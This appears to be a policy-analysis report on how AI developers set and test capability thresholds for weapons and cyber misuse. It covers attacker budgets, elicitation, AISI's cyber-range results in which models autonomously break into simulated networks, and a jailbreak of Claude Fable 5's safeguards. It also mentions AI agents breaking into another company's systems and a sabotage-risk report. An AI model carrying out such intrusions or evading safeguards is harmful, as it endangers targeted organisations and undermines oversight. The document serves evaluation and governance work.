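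A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not do this. The message that changed the outcome took almost no effort to write, but the whole attempt also used a billion tokens of output and about $100,000. Anthropic did not report a run with the large budget and the original prompt, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from each change. Still, a low score followed by a price forecast would have poorly predicted what the model could do a week later.

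A cryptographer can calculate how much work each extra bit of key length adds to a known attack and choose a longer key before releasing a product. AI developers have no comparable formula relating a model's design to the effort of causing a particular harm with it. For gradual gains, a developer can set a retest date from the observed trend. For sudden gains, it needs a rule that a new technique triggers an immediate retest, and safeguards that are ready before the result comes in.

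## The attackers described in AI developers' safety policies

AI developers already base some of their capability thresholds on who the attacker is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. Four of the largest, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, describe the attacker's skill fairly often, money less often and time hardly at all. They also describe people who want a biological weapon in more detail than they describe hackers.

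### Chemical and biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives the usual form of a biological threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. This wording specifies an attacker and a baseline but does not define "limited" or "significantly".

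Individual companies fill some of the gaps. The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon and using it | Not stated |
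| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities | Work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat without human help | Not stated |
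| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Meta, known medium-impact weapons | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Complex laboratory work, or a more damaging attack | No general-purpose AI |
| Meta, high-impact weapons | A well-resourced, highly skilled group | Producing a high-impact agent at scale, or upgrading a weaker one | No general-purpose AI |

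Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most specific. Anthropic describes an attacking team's money and staff, the one kind of expert the team lacks, and a harm at least as bad as COVID-19. In principle, a tester could give one team the model and another team a leading specialist, then compare the designs they produce for a harmless substitute task. But Anthropic sets no time limit, and a team that needs six months is far more dangerous than one that needs ten years.

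An earlier Anthropic threshold, added in March 2025, was vaguer. It covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop such weapons (Anthropic 2026, version history). That phrase could describe a dozen scientists in a borrowed laboratory or a ministry with hundreds, so two careful evaluators could test the same model against quite different attackers. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons again in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The new wording is easier to test, but it describes a different attacker, so a result under the old wording does not carry over. Similarly, a shutter that resisted an earlier version of "toolkit E" has not necessarily been tested against the current one.

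Fixed baselines avoid the "slippery slope", but OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline can lead to different results for the same model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its help counts as uplift under OpenAI's threshold and as part of the baseline under Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's thresholds as having no comparison case, which is true of its cyber thresholds but not of the threshold with the 2021 baseline.

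Fixed baselines get harder to test each year. A control group for a 2021 baseline would need search engines without AI summaries, laboratory supplies at 2021 prices, and members who had learned nothing from chatbots since then. Evaluators will probably compare the model with today's internet and then estimate how much today's internet differs from the baseline.

### Cyberattacks

The companies are much less specific about hackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate. Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold in its current table. Google DeepMind has one, for a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but does not specify who receives the help.

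OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, and both describe what the model can do by itself:

- A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.
- A model reaches the Critical threshold if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

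OpenAI's Critical threshold assumes the attacker contributes almost no skill or labour, which makes it an extreme kind of effort-based threshold. But it doesn't account for the cost of computing. A model that finds such a flaw for $200 and one that needs $2 million could both qualify, though the first puts the attack within reach of far more people.

The High threshold has the opposite problem. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "pretty vague" and notes that a model might greatly help human hackers well before it automates their work. This gap is serious because a skilled hacker working ten times as fast could do a lot of damage with a model that still needs supervision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to describing attacker effort, as its examples of cyber risk include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

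OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and on 1 September, after further tests, it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the threshold in plainer terms. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is a little looser than the original wording, because a person who approves a plan each morning is intervening but not guiding each step. The difference may be only a simplification for the public, but it shows that the threshold can be read in different ways. Evaluators would probably disagree less if they had to record the hours of human help and the money spent.

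### Meta's comparison with a human team

Meta comes closest to measuring a hacker's effort. In one of its scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert human teams a month or more on average to find. The model has to do this for "significantly less cost and/or time" than anyone could manage without frontier AI. Another scenario applies the same test to breaking into an organisation with typical security for its kind.

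In effort-based terms, this is a relative threshold. The effort without the model, E0(t), is at least one team-month for the software flaws, but Meta gives no number for the ratio k. If a model cuts the work from four weeks to two, evaluators could disagree about whether the saving is significant. They could also disagree about an attack that becomes faster but costs more.

The baseline also changes over time. If conventional bug-finding tools improve, some flaws that used to take a month will take a week and no longer count. If software companies fix the easy flaws, a larger share of those left will take over a month. The list of flaws a tester should use therefore depends on the date, even for the same model.

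Meta sets numerical pass marks for its tests. It starts with simple hacking exercises, each with a single target and minimal defences, and measures the chance that the model solves an exercise at least once in ten independent attempts (pass@10). If the model scores below 75 percent in every category of exercise, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats the risk as high until it has run more realistic tests.

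Ten attempts is in effect an assumption about the attacker's budget. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

To score 75 percent in ten attempts, a model needs a success rate of about 13 percent per attempt. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has the same 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once with a success rate of only 1.4 percent. A model with that lower rate would score 13 percent on Meta's test and pass easily.

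The calculation assumes that the exercises are equally hard and the attempts are independent. Real attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reason, so 90 more will usually help less than calculated. Still, a fixed number of attempts becomes less realistic as attempts get cheaper. Meta could publish the success rate per attempt and the cost, so that others could recalculate the score for a larger budget.

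To rate a model as high risk after the realistic tests, Meta looks for reliable success on difficult tasks, such as completely breaking into a simulated company network within ten attempts without setting off standard alarms, or writing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. An outsider could check either result. But neither criterion includes the savings in cost and time that Meta uses to define the threat, although it may consider costs elsewhere in its assessment.

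### A student with three months and $1 million

A company could also write a cyber threshold around a particular person and budget, such as a computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. This sounds precise, but a tester would still have many choices to make:

| Part of the effort | What the description settles | What a tester still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months | Full-time work or evenings only |
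| Skill | A computer science undergraduate | First year or final year, and any experience of hacking |
| Knowledge | Nothing | Whether the student has the target's source code or network plans |
| Access | Nothing | Whether the student starts outside the network or with a stolen password |
| Equipment | Rented computers | Whether the student can practise on a copy of the target |
| Money | $1 million of computing | The date of the prices, and whether any of it can pay for help |

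The last choice matters most because anyone with $1 million could hire several professional hackers for three months, and the student's own inexperience would then hardly matter. The threshold makes sense only if the student can spend the money on nothing but computing. That might be true of a student who has stolen access to a company's cloud account, but such an attacker is unusual.

The date of the prices matters almost as much. At the rate Roodman and Bye found, which overstates the change for a single model, $1 million buys what $13 million bought a year earlier. A policy could avoid this problem by specifying an amount of computing instead of a sum of money, but then it would not account for the growing number of people who can afford that amount.

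The company would also have to specify the harm and the chance of success. Suppose it recruits 20 students, gives them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and asks them to break into a realistic copy of a hospital network. If all 20 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The computing alone could cost $20 million. A control group without the model would cost less in computing but require another 20 students and three months.

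Few companies would repeat such a trial for every model. In a cheaper approach borrowed from smartcard evaluation, testers could give a student a network with one defence switched off, or the answer to one difficult step, and estimate how much longer the whole attack would take. They would have to justify the estimate, as with open samples. This test would be less direct than a full trial, but a laboratory could repeat it within weeks when a better scaffold appeared.

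### From effort to expected harm

Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" suggests that developers could also define a cyber threshold in terms of probability. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from each success.

Suppose that 50 groups a year would attempt an attack without AI, that 1 percent would succeed, and that each success would cause $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If a model makes the attack easy enough for 100 groups to attempt it, each with a 3 percent chance of success, the expected harm rises to $6 billion a year. The model has added $5 billion a year of expected harm, and a company could set its threshold at a given amount of added harm.

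This approach covers a danger that a test of one attacker misses. A model that helps thousands of people a little may cause more harm than one that helps a few people a lot. The approach also accounts for defenders' work, since faster repairs reduce the chance that an attack succeeds.

Testing the model may show whether 3 percent is a reasonable figure, but it provides little evidence of how many groups will try. The additional harm would be $0.2 billion if 20 groups made the attempt and $29 billion if 500 did. Google DeepMind publishes no figure for "severe scale" and no method for estimating attempts, so outsiders cannot repeat its judgement. Expected harm seems more useful for choosing how much effort a threshold should require than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed it.

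Other companies leave similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve developers below 25 percent on how well they defined the amount of risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

A vague threshold causes the most trouble when a model is close to it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, although its policy required such a report only for models that had crossed the threshold.

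That threshold concerned research inside AI companies, so it involved no attacker. Anthropic has since added numbers to the threshold that replaced it. A model now crosses the new threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Even so, Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Numbers make disagreements easier to see, but people can still disagree about what to count.

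The cost condition is worth copying. Google DeepMind has a similar condition for automated research, which must cost roughly the same as the human team. Both companies evidently accept that an ability matters less if it is too expensive to use, but neither applies that reasoning to hackers, who usually have much smaller budgets than AI companies.

OpenAI acted before it was sure about Astra. Two weeks before the final decision, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its monitoring and paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the early evidence about Astra and partly because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems in July. It also plans to revise its *Preparedness Framework*. Treating "cannot rule out" as a reason to act is sensible, since the model may already be over the threshold while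 the company waits for proof.

### Allowing for better elicitation

The first policies set numerical margins to allow for later gains. In 2024 Google DeepMind planned tests that would give warning when a model passed them. It wanted to be confident that this would happen before the model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic also used a sixfold margin at first. It repeated its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of improvements to the model, and extended the three months to six in October 2024.

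These rules were hard to follow. In a review that month, Anthropic found that its most recent tests were three days late and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The company considered the resulting risk low, but a sixfold margin offers little protection if testers have underestimated the model's capabilities.

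Anthropic dropped the numerical margin because nobody could predict confidently how large it should be. The 2024 policy instead required testers to match the effort they expected from attackers and to estimate informally how future improvements would change the results. The current rules depend more on regular reports and on the companies' judgement:

| Company | Elicitation in tests | When the company looks again |
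|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed method in the policy | A risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" | Frequent automated tests, with deeper studies from time to time |
| Google DeepMind | Scaffolds, more computing at run time and other aids that people are likely to use | Before a new model's first release, and when a later version is materially more capable |
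| Meta | Helpful-only versions, scaffolds built for the task and generous token budgets | When it adds tools or makes other major changes, or when circumstances materially alter its assessment |

Anthropic's reports cover every model it offers to the public, including old ones, so a better technique could affect an old model's rating within six months. But the policy does not require new tests for each report, so the company could repeat a result from the model's launch. That would be like renewing a safe's certificate without testing the safe against the latest grinder.

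Google DeepMind replaced its fixed margin with an "alert threshold", set low enough to give warning before the next full assessment. For example, if a model's score is rising by 2 points a month and assessments are six months apart, the alert threshold should be at least 12 points below the dangerous level. The company can test more often if progress speeds up. It can also move the threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the dangerous level. Moving the threshold avoids needless alarms, but it also lets the company loosen its warning system after an alert. Publishing the reason for each change would make the system easier to trust.

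Most of these triggers depend on the developer's own actions, so they would not apply if an outsider published a scaffold that doubled an old model's success rate. Meta's rule about changed circumstances and Google DeepMind's monitoring after release could cover this case, but neither company names a new outside technique as an automatic reason to retest.

Meta gives more detail about its tests than the other developers do. Its testers look for easily fixed failures in records of the model's attempts. They give the model more tokens until its performance stops improving or it reaches the limit of its context window. If Meta plans to release the weights, it also trains the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most that others could achieve with it. However, the point at which performance stops improving depends on the scaffold, so a larger token budget can bring further gains with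 a better scaffold.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to use up-to-date elicitation methods that at least match what the relevant attackers could do, including scaffolds, fine-tuning and extra computing at run time. This is a better rule than a fixed margin because the tests have to improve as attackers do.

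Defining a threshold by attacker effort makes the description of the attacker much more important. Testers would have to match a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold. They could justify spending either $10,000 or $1 million to match Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors". If a cyber threshold describes no attacker, testers would first have to decide whom to match, and that decision could determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

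## UK tests of how measured cyber capability rises with spending

Testers can vary an attacker's spending on computing more easily than the attacker's skill or patience, because they only have to run the same model on the same tasks with a higher spending limit. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with hacking tasks, partly with the company Irregular, which has its own set of such tests. Recent models solved noticeably more tasks with higher limits, enough to change whether they crossed a plausible threshold.

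### Raising the limit on the same tasks

AISI's "narrow" cyber tasks require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. Until late 2025, testers could set a low token budget and still measure most of a model's capability. Models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake, so longer attempts mostly added cost without improving results.

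For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the two organisations checked whether this was still true. Each tested leading models on some of its private tasks, using models released before November 2025 and others released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in which the model acts and sees the result. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave the models a tool that condensed the earlier history, and Irregular did something similar.

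Both groups of models improved with larger budgets, and the newer ones improved more. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is at most eight tasks, since AISI's full set has 96. Even so few tasks matter, because a capability threshold usually concerns the hardest things a model can do.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds 5 points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22 points, and gaining another 22 requires raising it to 1 billion.

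Single attempts were still cheap. With the limit at 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per attempt on its easier tasks, up to $20 on most of the hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. Testing becomes expensive when attempts are repeated across many tasks. At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800 per model.

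AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* argues that testers should report capability as a curve showing how success changes with the amount of computing used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. AISI also tried larger token budgets in other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. Performance on mathematics and academic questions improved by about 22 percent with budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

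On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model that writes an attack program can run it, see it fail and try again, but it gets no such signal when it gives poor medical advice. If AISI is right, a larger token budget may also help less with planning laboratory work on a dangerous virus, since the feedback comes from experiments that take days. AISI did not test this, and its cyber results are weak evidence about biological thresholds.

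Measured capability may not rise with spending in all security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but on BOTS v1 Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a fairly low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily do better. These are only two benchmarks, but they suggest that a bigger budget could help attackers more than defenders.

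Testers in the same study recorded completed attempts and then worked out which would have succeeded under a lower limit. This saves money because one set of expensive runs can supply the scores for all smaller budgets. The method could slightly underrate a model on a small budget, because the model might work differently if told about the limit.

### Time horizons and an 8-hour threshold

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI mostly uses an 80 percent chance. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

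AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's success rates and finds the task length at which success falls to 80 percent. The answer depends heavily on the token budget:

| | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
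| The most capable models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

A policy might require stronger safeguards once a model can complete 8-hour hacking tasks with 80 percent reliability. The most capable models are well below this threshold at the smaller budget and well above it at the larger one. If the horizon rises smoothly between the two budgets, they cross the threshold at about 21 million tokens. At the prices AISI paid in March, even the larger budget cost less than $60 per attempt, so a company could hardly argue that an attacker couldn't afford the extra spending.

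Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit affects them most. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed at a task with the time a person would need, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. It found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, although individual tasks varied a lot. At those exponents, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

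The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can't solve longer tasks.

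AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models released at different times. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The test is a sensible way to follow a trend, but using it to decide whether a model is dangerous would be a mistake.

The trend also depends on the token budget. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of a large budget. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the small budget, a trend 60 percent steeper doubles it every 2.9 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about sixfold at the small budget and seventeenfold at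 the large one. A company that used the small-budget trend to schedule its next test could wait far too long.

These estimates rest on few models. The 4.7-month figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but AISI made that check before adding Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which did much better than the trend predicted. On roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

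### One long attempt or many short ones

To show why budgets matter for policy, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. An attacker with 50 million tokens could instead make 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

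1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72%

By this calculation, many short attempts are far better than one long attempt, but the calculation applies only to a single task on which the model has a 5 percent chance of success each time. AISI's success rates are averages over many tasks, and very different success rates on the individual tasks can produce the same average. The table shows what 25 independent attempts at each of 100 tasks would achieve in three hypothetical cases.

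| How a model averages 5 percent on 100 tasks | Share of tasks solved after 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| It has a 5 percent chance on every task | 72% |
| It has a 50 percent chance on 10 tasks and none on the others | 10% |
| It always solves 5 tasks and never solves the others | 5% |

An average of 5 percent is therefore compatible with any result from 5 to 72 percent. A tester can narrow the range by publishing the success rate for each task and checking whether repeated attempts fail for the same reason.

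Short attempts also fail at a task that needs more tokens than each attempt allows. No model that AISI tested could complete a simulated attack called The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. A thousand attempts of 2 million tokens each would probably all have failed, despite using 2 billion tokens in total.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared continuing a single attempt with starting new ones, using four AI agent systems on four benchmarks and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It used Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many separate attempts and keeping the best result adds 400 points. Continuing a single attempt could add more than that at first, but the gains slowed as the budget grew, and eventually it was better to spend the tokens on new attempts. A capable attacker would therefore probably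 split the budget into several fairly long attempts, and testers looking for the least effort an attack requires should do the same.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure of what an attacker has to pay, which a success rate doesn't measure. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In the hypothetical example below, a model makes 100 attempts at one task under each spending limit and stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds.

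| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total spending | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | 20 | $460 | $23 |
| $20 | 30 | $1,560 | $52 |

With a $1 limit, almost every attempt stops before the model makes much progress, so the attacker pays for 99 failures to get one success. A $5 limit gives the model enough time to finish the task in many attempts. Raising the limit to $20 brings ten more successes, but 70 attempts still fail, at $20 each. Many of them failed because the model made a fatal mistake early on or pursued an approach that could not work, so more money only let it continue for longer.

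AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on sets of difficult tasks. They suggest that testers look for the lowest point of the curve, to avoid stopping too early or paying for tokens that achieve nothing.

The same reasoning applies to AISI's example of 5 and 30 percent success rates. If every attempt used its full budget, the short attempts would use 40 million tokens per success and the long ones about 167 million. On a single task, the attacker would therefore do better with short attempts. If the rates are averages over many tasks, the comparison is again misleading, because a few easy tasks could account for all the short attempts' successes.

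The lowest point of the curve can also be a misleading basis for a threshold. A criminal who would break into any of a thousand companies will look for the cheapest success, but someone who wants to attack one particular hospital may have to pay for the long attempts. Evaluators should therefore calculate cost per success separately for each harm, at a budget appropriate to that harm.

If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated, but the failures still give a lower bound. If a tester spends $1,000 on many equally expensive, independent attempts and all of them fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the average cost per success is above about $330. Cost per success also usually covers only computing. An estimate of attacker effort would have to add the hours a person spends preparing the attack and the price of a stolen password.

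### Attacks on simulated company networks

A real break-in usually involves many steps across several computers. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out such attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a planned route of 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

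In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results were still improving at 100 million tokens. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. Because it got stuck in the office part of the network, this failure is weak evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment.

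By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, although the first success on Cooling Tower is some evidence that the newer version was better. Both versions had the same name, so a threshold result needs to identify the exact version as well as the budget.

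In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. A single success still shows that the attack is possible, which is enough for a threshold based on what an attacker can achieve at all. By then, four closed models had also completed the range, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

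The same token budget can cost very different amounts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Opus 4.5, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Comparing attackers' costs across models therefore requires a limit in money, although a token limit is convenient for testing one model.

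The Last Ones was weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route through it. AISI planted no route through a harder range, Zero Energy, and gave it much stronger protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. To succeed, a model had to obtain a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

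| Model | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 15.4 hours |

These figures come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, less than the limit AISI had set for The Last Ones. It succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in that title is far below the median time, so it cannot describe a typical run. At the 95 percent confidence level, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent under the test's conditions.

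Those conditions helped the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not get the same result just by paying $168. No person or AI system responded to the attack while it was happening. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked poorly in the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security updates.

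The most awkward problem was a mistake in the network's router. Zorz explains that it let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. A smartcard evaluator who had used a shortcut that real attackers might lack would also estimate the effort needed without it. The attack on Zero Energy cost $168 with the shortcut, and it might have cost more or failed altogether on a network without the router mistake.

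But in some ways Zero Energy was harder to attack than a real network. It had no careless employees to trick and no forgotten old machines, both of which often make a break-in easier. AISI also thinks the models might do better with a stronger scaffold, a larger budget or a person to guide them. It did not test how much easier either model would make a human hacker's work, so the test provides no baseline for judging whether either model crosses a relative threshold.

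## A severity scale for AI jailbreaks scored against current tools

AISI switched off the safeguards before testing the OpenAI models on Zero Energy. An attacker who uses a public model has to get past its safeguards first, and some jailbreaks give an attacker far more help than others. In mid-2026, Anthropic and several partners drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to rate how serious jailbreaks are. The rating depends partly on what other tools can do on the day of the assessment, so the same jailbreak can score lower a year later.

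### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work and made Claude Fable 5 public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests.

Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted the government. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

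Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic shared the report with, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

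Officials seem to have been more worried about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, even a harmless answer matters if it shows that users can get past the safeguards. But the Amazon report was weak evidence of a dangerous failure, because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. A user can get answers to some of these requests without getting anything an attacker would value.

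The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version within days.

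### Four scores and five levels

The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
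| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain is scored up to 4. If it is zero, Anthropic stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, or "Informational". Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. CJS-1 is low, CJS-2 medium, CJS-3 high and CJS-4 critical, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's highest- and lowest-rated examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety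 behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, so its score falls if the model produces many false leads and only an expert can pick out the good ones. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak could therefore be hard for a good hacker to operate and still add a lot to what that hacker can do.

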